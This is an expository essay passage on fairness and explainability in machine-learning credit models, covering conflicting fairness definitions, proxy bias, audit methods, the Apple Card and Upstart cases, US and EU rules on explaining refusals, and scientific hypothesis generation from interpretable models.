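Doshi-Velez and Kim give loan approval as an example of a decision where fairness may be too abstract to write fully into a system. Researchers have written many precise definitions of fairness, but these conflict, so a lender that builds one into its objective will usually violate another.

### Definitions that conflict

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for a loan, and we somehow know which of the refused applicants would have repaid. All the numbers are invented.

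| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 420 |
| Approved, then default | 30 | 21 |
| Refused | 400 | 580 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 280 | 406 |
| All who repay or would have repaid | 850 | 805 |

Whether the lender has treated the groups fairly depends on the definition:

- *Equal approval rates*, also called demographic parity. The lender fails, with rates of 60% and 42%.
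- *Equal opportunity*, which means equal approval rates among people who would repay. The lender fails again, with 67% and 50%.
- *Equal default rates among approved applicants*. The lender passes, with 5% in each group.

The lender could equalise the approval rates by approving another 180 people from group B. If it picked them at random from those it had refused, 54 of them would default, and the default rate among group B's borrowers would rise from 5% to 12.5%. People in group B who would repay would still have a slightly lower chance of approval than those in group A who would repay (65% against 67%). To close that gap, the lender would have to approve 62% of group B, a higher share than in group A.

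A little algebra shows why this happens. Let p be the share of a group who would repay, t the share of those people whom the lender approves, and f the share of would-be defaulters whom it approves. Among the group's borrowers, the number of defaulters for each person who repays is

f(1 − p) / (tp)

If t and f are the same for both groups but p differs, this number must differ too, unless f is zero. In the example, p is 85% for group A and 80.5% for group B, so a lender with equal t and f would have about 37% more defaulters per repayer in group B than in group A. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, cite theoretical work on such conflicts by Kleinberg and colleagues and by Chouldechova. In their own tests, different measures of fairness ranked lending models differently.

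Better predictions reduce the conflict between the definitions. A perfect model would approve all 850 repayers in group A and all 805 in group B, and no approved applicant would default. It would satisfy the second and third definitions and nearly satisfy the first, with approval rates of 85% and 80.5%.

Real lenders also can't measure equal opportunity directly, because they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. *Best Practices for Responsible Machine Learning in Credit Scoring* (2024) discusses *reject inference*, a family of methods that use information from refused applications to fill this gap. The recorded defaults may also reflect past discrimination. In the full report on their tests, also called *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) give the example of lenders that unfairly charged minority borrowers higher interest.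 The higher payments would have caused some of those borrowers to default, and a model trained on the records would treat the defaults as evidence about the borrowers.

So premise 2 of the argument from incompleteness, that nobody can write the missing desideratum into the objective, is not quite right for fairness. People can write fairness down in several ways, but they still have to choose between them, even when they have an explanation of the model.

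### Proxies and biases that nobody looked for

A common proposal is to delete race and sex from the data, which prevents the model from treating two applicants with identical finances differently because of their race. But other features can act as *proxies*, carrying much of the same information.

The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) explains how ordinary credit records do this. People with little access to mainstream banks, who tend to belong to communities of colour, may turn to payday lenders. These lenders typically don't report loans that borrowers repay, but unpaid loans often appear in credit reports, so a payday loan can hurt a borrower's credit record but rarely helps it.

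Deleting sensitive attributes also fails in practice. In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) trained a logistic regression without these attributes on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. The model still gave a marginalised group favourable outcomes at 0.67 times the rate of other applicants. The health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race either.

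Other biases go unnoticed because nobody thinks to look for them, such as the gender bias in word embeddings that Doshi-Velez and Kim mention. In an embedding, words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists of numbers. If the training text mentions nurses mostly as women and engineers mostly as men, "nurse" can end up closer to "she" and "engineer" closer to "he", and software that uses the embedding to sort job applications may favour men for engineering jobs. Anyone who suspects this bias can test for it by comparing distances between words, without knowing how the computer produced the numbers. But the developers had to suspect it first, and they could not have learned from a list of protected groups that they should check the word "nurse".

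Loan audits have the same weakness. Auditors can compare approval rates only for groups that are on a list and whose members they can identify.

### A worked audit

Suppose that an auditor examines the lender from the first example. The audit has four steps, and again the numbers are invented.

To measure the gap in approval rates, the auditor needs only the model's decisions and each applicant's group. The rates are 60% and 42%, so their ratio, which lenders call the *adverse impact ratio*, is 42/60, or 0.70. Blattner and colleagues report that 0.8 is a frequent benchmark and that some firms use 0.9 internally. The gap is 18 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.2, so chance is not a plausible cause.

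**Find the features that drive it.** Suppose that the model is a formula like the loan formula from the start, but with four features. For each feature, the auditor multiplies its weight by the difference between the two groups' averages:

| Feature | Weight | Average, group A | Average, group B | Contribution to the gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.21 |
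| Income (thousands) | −0.02 | 55 | 45 | 0.20 |
| Years of credit history | −0.05 | 12 | 8 | 0.20 |
| Past loan from a finance company | 0.6 | 10% | 35% | 0.15 |

On average, the model puts group B's log odds of default 0.76 higher than group A's, and no single feature accounts for most of the gap. To explain the gap, the auditor can read each feature's contribution off the model's formula. For a black-box model, the auditor would have to estimate the contributions with a post-hoc method.

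**The auditor then checks whether default risk justifies each feature.** This means testing whether the feature helps to predict default within group A and within group B separately, because a feature that only tells the groups apart would be useless within either one. Suppose the first three features pass, but removing the finance-company loan lowers the model's AUC only from 0.780 to 0.779. The test requires data on who repaid and doesn't require an explanation. But a person still has to decide whether it is reasonable to count such a loan against an applicant, and the list from the previous step shows which features require that decision.

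**Search for a better model.** A *less discriminatory alternative* is a model that serves the lender's purpose about as well but with a smaller gap. The developer can train many versions with different features and settings and compare them. Another way is to add the gap to the objective:

objective = prediction error + λ × gap between the groups

If λ is zero, this is ordinary training. Higher values make the computer accept some loss of accuracy in return for a smaller gap, so a range of values produces a menu of models. Suppose that the lender wants to keep making 1,020 loans in total:

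| Model | AUC | Approved, group A | Approved, group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.780 | 600 | 420 | 0.70 |
| Without the finance-company loan | 0.779 | 590 | 430 | 0.73 |
| Best alternative from the search | 0.776 | 550 | 470 | 0.85 |

Deleting the weakest feature does little to close the gap, partly because the weights on the other features shift to compensate. The alternative closes half or more of the gap and only slightly lowers accuracy, though 50 people in group A are denied loans they would otherwise have received. The search needs features, outcomes and group membership but no explanation, so an auditor could go straight from the first step to the last without learning why the original model produced the gap.

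Auditors can use inputs and outputs to test a language model that reads loan applications by submitting the same application twice and changing only the applicant's stated race, or a name that suggests it. If the recommendation changes, race is affecting it. But this test cannot detect racial gaps that come from proxies such as income and credit history, because those are the same in both copies.

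### The Apple Card inquiry

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the Apple Card had offered him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar experience. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, faced accusations that it used a "black box" that discriminated against women.

The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated, using data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. It used a regression to compare outcomes for men and women with similar credit characteristics, found that the outcomes were similar, and concluded that the bank had not broken fair lending law. For every person who complained to the department, the bank could identify the factors behind its decision, such as credit score, debt and missed payments. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit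 histories, for instance because only one was named on the mortgage.

The explanations helped to clear the model of suspicion, which is an unusual use for them. They might have prevented the complaints if customers had received them earlier, and the department criticised the bank for its lack of transparency. But the main evidence about discrimination came from the regression, which doesn't require an explanation of the model. A lender that supplies its own explanations can also choose ones that make a biased model look reasonable, so auditors need to check them against the model's actual decisions.

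The regression could not rule out every kind of unfairness, because it compared people with similar credit characteristics and so excluded any gap that comes from differences in those characteristics. In the worked audit, a regression that controlled for all four features would find no difference between groups A and B, even though the approval ratio is 0.70. The department acknowledged that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate inequality, but its report doesn't give approval rates for men and women or describe a search for a less discriminatory model.

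### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart is an online lending platform whose machine learning model uses unconventional data, including applicants' education. In 2020 two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, raised concerns that this could disadvantage people who attended historically Black colleges. The three organisations agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor with access to the model and its data.

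Before the testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the incomes so that colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group matched other colleges on average.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) describes how the firm looked for proxies. It trained separate models to predict borrowers' sex and age from Upstart's features and scored them with F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds. For sex, guesses based on past proportions scored 0.649 and the models scored at most 0.748, which the firm did not consider a substantial gain. For whether a borrower was at least 62, the score rose from 0.062 with guesses to 0.557 with a model.

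The age result is unsurprising because many credit features measure how long something has lasted. The firm therefore retrained Upstart's model separately on younger and older borrowers, with and without the suspect features. The features still improved predictions for at least one group, so their value did not come entirely from revealing age. Lenders can weaken such proxies by capping them, for example by treating all accounts older than ten years alike.

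These tests covered only the model's input features. A complex model may internally combine several features into something that predicts race, even if none does so alone, and the firm said its method could not detect this. An explanation might help to find such combinations, but FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) says that existing tools cannot directly identify them in complex models either.

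Relman Colfax then measured approval rates. The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, the level at which the firm had decided to search for alternatives. Unlike the New York regulator, the firm did not control for credit characteristics, because a less discriminatory model may exist even if every feature is legitimate. It had to estimate applicants' race and left out Native American and multiracial applicants because the estimates for them were too unreliable.

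The search covered many combinations of features and settings, and the firm focused on two of the resulting models:

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error (points on Upstart's scale) | 4.8 | 15.3 |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Improved | At least 0.90 |
| Change in number of loans accepted | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in lending partners' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

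The profit figures assume that the existing model's predictions are correct, although the firm had evidence that the model overestimated defaults. The firm favoured Model 2 because its extra error was smaller than the uncertainty of about 10 points in the existing model's own score. In a separate experiment by the firm, an alternative model was 8.9 points worse than a baseline on loans from the training period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This suggests that small differences in a test score may not last, but the firm had used some of the later loans to choose the alternative's features, so the comparison was not a fair test.

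Relman Colfax never formally recommended Model 2 because Upstart replaced its model before the analysis was finished. The final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), says that Upstart adopted nearly all of Relman Colfax's recommendations but rejected its standard for judging accuracy. Under that standard, an alternative model was acceptable if its error fell within the existing model's range of uncertainty. Upstart wanted to measure the difference between the two models directly, and argued that its business depends on offering investors the most accurate predictions possible.

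Upstart's method is better for testing whether one model is less accurate than another, because it compares them on the same loans. But with enough data, it can detect differences too small to matter. The firm also pointed out that developers have tuned the existing model to do well on the chosen score, so an alternative will usually do at least slightly worse. A lender that insists on equal accuracy may therefore search carefully and never adopt an alternative. Neither statistics nor an explanation of either model can settle how much accuracy a lender should give up.

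### When a correct explanation doesn't lead to a repair

Relman Colfax found its alternatives by searching rather than by explaining the model and correcting it. Blattner and colleagues compared these two approaches with FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre. They tested explanation tools from seven companies and several open-source tools on models that predicted defaults from US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. The models ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of features.

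Each tool had to identify the ten features that contributed most to the gap between minority applicants and others. The researchers didn't know the true answer, so they used two indirect checks. They reweighted the data until the identified features had the same distribution in both groups, and measured how much the gap shrank. They also changed the identified features in the applicants' favour and compared the effect with that of changing random or closely correlated features.

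The best tools did well on both checks, but some did no better than picking features at random. The weak tools either measured only a feature's correlation with minority status, ignoring how much the model relied on it, or removed features one at a time to see the effect. Any two of the best tools agreed on about eight of the ten features for the simple models and about six for the complex ones. The weakest tools agreed on fewer than one.

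The researchers then asked for fairer models. Some participants proposed dropping the features to which their tools had attributed the gap. Dropping them barely reduced the gap and often made the predictions much worse. Automated searches, including some that made the gap part of the objective, produced models with smaller gaps and little loss of accuracy. The improvements held on a new set of applicants in which the minority share was 30% instead of about 20%.

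Premise 3 of the argument from incompleteness seems to hold for the best tools, since they identified features that contributed to the gap. Premise 5, that someone can then fix the fault, largely failed for the obvious repair, which is to delete those features. The gap in a lending model is usually spread over many correlated features, so if a developer deletes a few, the others can take their place. In the pneumonia case, by contrast, the asthma pattern was mostly in one term, which a person could delete or redraw.

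However, the test was somewhat unfair to explanations. The credit bureau required the researchers to hide some feature descriptions, so the companies could not fully use their knowledge of lending. A compliance officer who can read the descriptions may spot a feature that no lender should use, whatever its effect on the gap. FinRegLab expects automated searches to replace the old method of reducing gaps, but still considers explanations useful for finding features so closely tied to race or sex that a lender should remove them.

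### The price of a smaller gap

Some lenders worry that a fairer model must be a much less accurate one. Alcarva's results suggest that the cost can be modest:

| Model | AUC | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| Model with adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

*Adversarial debiasing* uses a second model during training to detect disparities in the first, and adjusts the first to reduce them. Another method, *reweighing*, gives some past cases more influence than others in training. It raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by only 0.011.

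The debiased model was more accurate and less unequal than the logistic regression, the interpretable model of the three. An interpretable model is therefore not necessarily fair. A reader could see every weight in the logistic regression, but the model would still have approved applicants from the group at two-thirds the rate of others.

The two studies disagree about whether complex models widen the gap. Alcarva found that they did before any correction. Blattner and colleagues found that their complex models were more accurate and had smaller gaps than most of their simple ones, but the simple models used far fewer features, so the difference may have come from the data rather than the type of model. Both studies found that models of any type had large gaps if nobody had tried to reduce them. Blattner and colleagues add that their models had not gone through the repeated testing and revision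 that a real lender's models would.

An average loss of accuracy also doesn't show who it harms. If a fairer model approves more people who then default, some of the people it was meant to help will end up in debt they can't repay. Relman Colfax checked for this by testing only how well its two alternative models predicted default. Model 2 did as well as Upstart's existing model at every level of risk. Model 4 refused fewer people who would have repaid, but approved more people who were likely to default.

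## Reasons owed to people refused credit

A lender can pass every audit and still refuse many people, who may want to know why the lender refused them, whether the data were right, and what would change the result. These questions are about one decision, whereas an auditor examines how the model treats applicants in general and needs data on thousands of them. An auditor's table of approval rates can't explain why one woman didn't get a car loan, and the reasons for her refusal may not show whether the lender treats men and women alike.

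### One applicant and two lists of reasons

With an additive model, finding reasons looks easy. Suppose that a lender uses this formula and approves anyone whose predicted risk is below 10%:

log odds of default = −2 + 0.7 × (missed payments) − 0.02 × (income in thousands) − 0.05 × (years of credit history)

An applicant with two missed payments in the past year, an income of 40 thousand and three years of credit history gets log odds of −1.55, or a risk of 17.5%, and the lender refuses. To say which features were most to blame, the lender has to compare the applicant with someone. The table uses two comparisons, with invented averages:

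| Feature | This applicant | Average, all applicants | Added log odds | Average, people just approved | Added log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 2 | 1 | 0.70 | 1.8 | 0.14 |
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 50 | 0.20 | 48 | 0.16 |
| Years of credit history | 3 | 10 | 0.35 | 10 | 0.35 |
| Total | | | 1.25 | | 0.65 |

Missed payments are the main reason for the refusal if the lender compares the applicant with all applicants. If the comparison is with people who only just got a loan, the short credit history comes first and missed payments come last, because people near the cut-off tend to have missed payments too. The official commentary on the US regulation accepts both methods. A lender using three features could list them all, but with hundreds of features, the choice of comparison determines which reasons the applicant hears.

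Neither list shows what would change the result. With one fewer missed payment, the applicant's risk would fall to 9.5% and the lender would approve. Otherwise, the applicant would need an income of about 72 thousand or another 13 years of credit history. It is useful for the applicant to know that one missed payment made the difference. If the lender's record of it is wrong, the applicant can dispute it, and if the record is right but ten months old, it will drop out of the formula in two months.

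### Why a black box gives more answers

A black-box model adds another difficulty, because the effect of one feature may depend on another. Suppose that a neural network adds one point to the log odds only if an applicant has both a missed payment and less than five years of credit history. Our applicant has both. A method that removes features one at a time will attribute the whole point to each of them, since removing either one removes the point. A method that starts from a clean record and adds the features in turn will attribute the whole point to whichever it adds last. *Shapley values*, a popular approach borrowed from game theory, average each feature's contribution over all possible orders and give each feature half a point.

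All of these correctly describe what the network computes, but they can produce different lists when other features are also candidates. The methods also replace a removed feature with different values, such as the average or another applicant's value. A lender could try several methods and send the least embarrassing list, and the applicant would have no way of knowing.

A GA2M can contain the same interaction but would show it as a separate term for the pair of features, so the lender could tell the applicant that the combination was the problem.

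### The duty to give reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending and entitles refused applicants to reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. A lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to send its decision. If it refuses, it must send an *adverse action notice*, which either states the specific reasons or tells the applicant of the right to ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

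According to the commentary on Regulation B, a lender must give the reasons that actually counted, even if the applicant can't see what they have to do with repaying a loan. Giving more than four is unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "missed payments" might be enough for our applicant, without any mention that one fewer would have led to approval. The law requires a true account of the decision, but that account may not justify the decision or give the applicant any advice.

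The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. A second circular, in 2023, warned lenders against ticking the closest item on the bureau's sample form when the real reason was something else, such as a detail of the applicant's spending.

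The bureau withdrew the 2022 circular in May 2025, according to a list kept by the consumer law centre NCLC. It was one of nearly 70 guidance documents revoked that month, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. It is less clear whether the 2023 circular still stands. But circulars only interpret the law, and the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, which contain no exception for complex models. A lender that can't find out why its model refused someone still can't lawfully skip the notice, though the withdrawal removed a clear statement of how the bureau would respond if it did.

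Another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, helps applicants check whether the data were right. If a consumer report contributed to the refusal, the lender must name the company that supplied it, and the applicant can get a free copy and dispute errors. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out that the applicant's rights therefore depend on where the lender got a record. For example, these protections cover a rent history from a reporting company, but may not cover the same history if the lender got it directly from the applicant.

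### The 2026 change to Regulation B

The notice matters more now that the CFPB has removed another protection. *Disparate impact* occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face produces a much worse outcome for a protected group. For nearly fifty years Regulation B recognised an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for disparate impact it did not intend. On 22 April 2026 the bureau published a rule deleting the test, and the rule took effect on 21 July.

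Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* says this is the first time the bureau has taken the position that the Act doesn't authorise disparate-impact claims. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most opposing the rule, and adopted it as proposed. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* reports that part of the bureau's reasoning was that the Supreme Court has never held that such claims are available under every anti-discrimination law.

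Under the rule, the ban on discouraging people from applying also now focuses on statements of an intent to discriminate, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The rule also restricts the special programmes through which for-profit lenders had offered credit to disadvantaged groups. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* says the rule practically eliminates them.

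Intentional discrimination remains illegal, including the deliberate use of a proxy for race or sex. But if a credit card issuer's model approves 60% of one group and 42% of another because of features that nobody chose in order to discriminate, the gap alone no longer makes the issuer liable under the amended regulation. Each refused applicant still gets a notice, but applicants can't tell from a reason like "short credit history" that the model refuses one group more often, so the notices can't replace the audit.

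Lenders can still face some disparate-impact claims under other laws. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows such claims. The CFPB can't change that by amending Regulation B. State law can reach other loans. In July 2025, for example, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general, who alleged among other things that its underwriting model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage.

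A presidential order in April 2025 directed federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in any context. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had stopped examining banks for disparate impact but would still look for intentional discrimination. This leaves private plaintiffs and the states to bring most disparate-impact cases.

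Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* calls it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading. Since 2024, federal courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Even a successful challenge might not help people whom lenders refuse in the meantime, because the Act protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down.

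### Regulators at odds over AI in lending

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, has pressed for explainable credit models for years. He has defined explainability as the degree to which a bank can understand how data and other features inform its credit decisions (ABA Banking Journal, 2023). The bank's understanding doesn't guarantee that the applicant will understand the decision too, but a bank can hardly write an honest notice about a decision it doesn't understand.

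Barr returned to the subject in November 2026 in a speech in Milan, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026). The speech was mostly about markets and cyberattacks, but he also said that AI must not reinforce biases in consumer lending. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that he said developers struggle to make models "well controlled, numerically and legally precise, explainable, and replicable".

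PYMNTS reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies in lending decisions. For instance, an employment gap may partly reflect time spent raising children. Outside housing, using such a proxy now breaks federal lending law only if the lender meant to discriminate.

Barr doesn't speak for the whole Federal Reserve. Michelle Bowman, its top regulator, said in July that banks should decide for themselves how best to use new technology (Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Bowman*).

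The OCC has taken a similarly light approach in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework issued on 4 November for examiners who review banks' use of AI, which the US government now calls "super intelligence". The framework sets no new expectations for banks (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use*, 2026) and tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. But Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026) notes that banks typically follow such guidance closely even though it isn't binding.

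Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the OCC's AI framework for banks leaves out the risk that AI will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) also reports the group's complaints that the framework doesn't hold boards and senior managers ultimately responsible and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate risk.

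The summary in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) supports some of this. The framework does mention explainability, as one factor a bank may consider when it classifies a use of AI. It acknowledges that opacity may make an outcome harder to explain and that AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations. It also says that boards and senior managers "may" set an appetite for AI risk and name accountable executives, which is weaker than saying they are responsible. The provision on risk appetite also fits poorly with the instruction that banks shouldn't have to define a separate appetite for AI risk, so the charge of inconsistency seems fair.

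Better Markets has also called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI. Regulation B already entitles applicants to most of this, but applicants have no one to check that the stated reasons are the real ones. The group's other demand, for independent audits of lending models, would do more to address that problem.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit agency's score can be such a decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily. An agency can therefore owe the person this information even when another company formally refuses the credit.

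The Court's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025 set out what the information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court ruled that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not.

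So the lender could give our applicant the whole formula and still fail the test, while "you would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment" might pass. The Court was asking for something close to a counterfactual explanation, which a lender can also produce for a black box. A company that says the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

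The EU's AI Act classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except for systems that detect fraud. Developers of high-risk systems must meet requirements including data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Article 86 gives people harmed by a decision based on such a system the right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide one, so it may matter mainly for decisions that fall outside the GDPR's rule because a human took part.

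The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for systems such as credit scoring until 2 December 2027 at the latest, and the European Parliament and the Council both backed that date in 2026. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter of the Act, but it depends on the same high-risk classification, so applicants probably can't use it any sooner.

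The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive may help people refused credit more than better-known laws do. It covers most consumer loans other than mortgages, and member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation, give their own view and have the lender review the decision.

### Why an accurate and fair model might still owe reasons

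The arguments for explanation so far have assumed that the model's objective leaves something out. Applicants have a claim to reasons even if it doesn't. A model that predicts defaults as well as anyone could, and passes whichever fairness test we prefer, will still refuse some people who would have repaid, because nobody can predict perfectly from a credit file. In the last section's invented audit, 280 of the 400 people refused in group A would have repaid. The model's good average performance does little for them, and they are also the people most likely to spot a payment recorded against the wrong account.

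The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), bases the right on people's interest in looking after themselves within institutions that have power over them. They need to know roughly what rules an institution applies so that they can plan around them and object when it applies them wrongly. Even a perfectly accurate lender would leave its applicants unable to do either if it never gave reasons.

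This seems right to me as far as it goes, though it supports some reasons more than others.

The case for telling people why they were refused credit is strong when the reason is a missed payment, which a person can dispute or avoid repeating. It is much weaker when the reason is something nobody can change, such as the year the person opened their first account. An applicant may also accept that a past loan from a finance company predicts default and still deny that it is a fair ground for refusal. A true explanation tells that applicant what to contest, but it doesn't settle whether the ground is fair.

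Critics reply that refused applicants mostly want the loan, and that a right to contest the decision, or a better decision, would be more useful to them than a letter giving reasons. In the US, applicants can use the notice to get a credit report corrected, but Regulation B does not require the lender to reconsider afterwards. A lender could also let people contest an unexplained refusal by having an employee review the whole application afresh.

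The argument that black boxes make better decisions also has some force. If a black box would approve 20 more people who go on to repay, insisting on a readable model denies those 20 people credit to give everyone else clearer reasons. How often lenders face this choice is uncertain. Alcarva's neural network was clearly more accurate than the logistic regression, but on the pneumonia data a model made of readable curves did as well as the black boxes.

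Contesting a decision is much harder for someone who doesn't know what it was based on, so the right to contest works better alongside a right to reasons. To contest a decision, though, a person needs only the data the lender used and the changes that would have altered the result. A lender can find such changes for a black box by altering the inputs and running it again. The advantage of an additive formula is that an outsider who has it can check the lender's letter with a pocket calculator.

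## Scientific understanding: when the prediction is not the goal

A scientist may not care about any single prediction. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention a car engineer who studies engine data to build a better car, not to predict which engines will fail. The engineer can train a model on the data, but its objective will be something like minimizing error in predicting failures. Since no objective fully captures knowledge, they conclude that the best anyone can do is ask for explanations and try to turn them into knowledge.

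### Predictions, hypotheses and accounts of why

The engineer might get any of these from the model:

| | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | This engine will probably fail within a year | Compare predictions with failures in a test set |
| Hypothesis | Engines that idle a lot in hot weather fail sooner | Run engines both ways on a test bench |
| Account of why | At idle, the pump moves too little coolant and one cylinder overheats | Fit a stronger pump and see whether that cylinder stays cool and the failures stop |

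The usual test score measures only how well a model predicts. Testing a hypothesis requires new data or an experiment, and an explanation of why something happens should also correctly predict the effect of intervening.

This makes premise 3 of the argument from incompleteness, that an explanation accurately shows what the model relies on, less important for generating hypotheses than for safety. An inaccurate explanation can still suggest a good hypothesis, and an engineer who misreads a model and tests a false one wastes only an experiment.

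### Jumps in risk at round numbers

A pattern that makes a model dangerous as a guide to treatment may still be useful to a researcher. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) looked for such patterns in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*. They assumed that a patient's underlying risk changes smoothly as a blood measurement rises. A jump in the death rate at a round number is therefore probably due to treatment decisions, because doctors often start a treatment when a measurement passes a threshold.

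The researchers trained generalised additive models on the old pneumonia data and on three sets of intensive care records that one hospital collected over three decades. To test each jump in a curve, they replaced it with a straight line and compared how well the two versions fitted the data:

T = log P(outcomes | curve with the jump) − log P(outcomes | curve with a straight line instead)

If T is 3, for example, the outcomes are about 20 times as probable under the curve with the jump. The researchers used a second test to look for curves that rise and then fall. As with the 2015 pneumonia model, they used 100 random resamples to see which patterns were stable.

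One of the curves was for creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. In the newest records, which cover 76,540 hospital stays, the risk of death was highest at 3 to 5 mg/dL and lower above that, even though higher levels mean worse kidney function. This suggests that the sickest patients were getting a treatment that might also help those with moderately high levels. The researchers checked the treatment records and found that the use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6. The sodium curve was similar, with risk falling above 150 mEq/L, where doctors gave more water and electrolytes.

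This is better evidence than the pneumonia team had about asthma, because none of that team's variables recorded intensive care. It is still only a match between two curves, and an imperfect one, because dialysis use first rises where risk is highest. Nobody has shown that earlier dialysis would save lives, and treating people too early can do harm. Lengerich and colleagues say establishing the cause will take studies that follow new patients.

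### Faces that sway judges

Reading curves is impossible when the input is a photograph. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, trained a neural network to predict from only the pixels of a mug shot whether a US judge would jail the defendant before trial. The network accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the variation that any of their models could predict. Detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the top and bottom quarters of its predictions, compared with 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes.

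Age, sex, race, skin colour and the facial features that psychologists had already studied explained only 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions. To find out what else it was using, the researchers did the following:

1. They generated pairs of artificial mug shots by altering a face so that the predicted chance of jail went up or down while as little else as possible changed.
2. They showed the pairs to people recruited online, who guessed which face had the higher predicted risk and learned whether they were right. Accuracy began slightly above 50% and reached nearly 70%.
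3. They asked these people to describe the difference. Many gave the same answer, which was that one face looked better groomed.
4. They had other people rate real mug shots for grooming, and the ratings correlated with the network's predictions.
5. They made new pairs that did not differ in grooming and repeated the process. This time people said that one face was heavier.

Judges were more likely to release defendants who were well-groomed or heavy-faced. Detention rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the most and least well-groomed quarters of defendants, and by 7 points between the most and least heavy-faced quarters. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known of either pattern.

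Using outsiders to name the features was a good precaution, because the researchers might have projected their own ideas onto the faces. Step 4 then checked whether the description fitted the network, a check that is missing from many uses of saliency maps.

The researchers also ran an experiment in which volunteers acted as judges. The volunteers saw a criminal record and a face that the researchers had randomly altered, and they chose jail more often when the face was less groomed or less heavy. This is evidence that the two features affect volunteers' imaginary decisions, but Ludwig and Mullainathan leave open whether they influence real judges. They also have no explanation for why a heavy face would help a defendant. The network gave them two hypotheses specific enough to test.

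### Teaching chess to grandmasters

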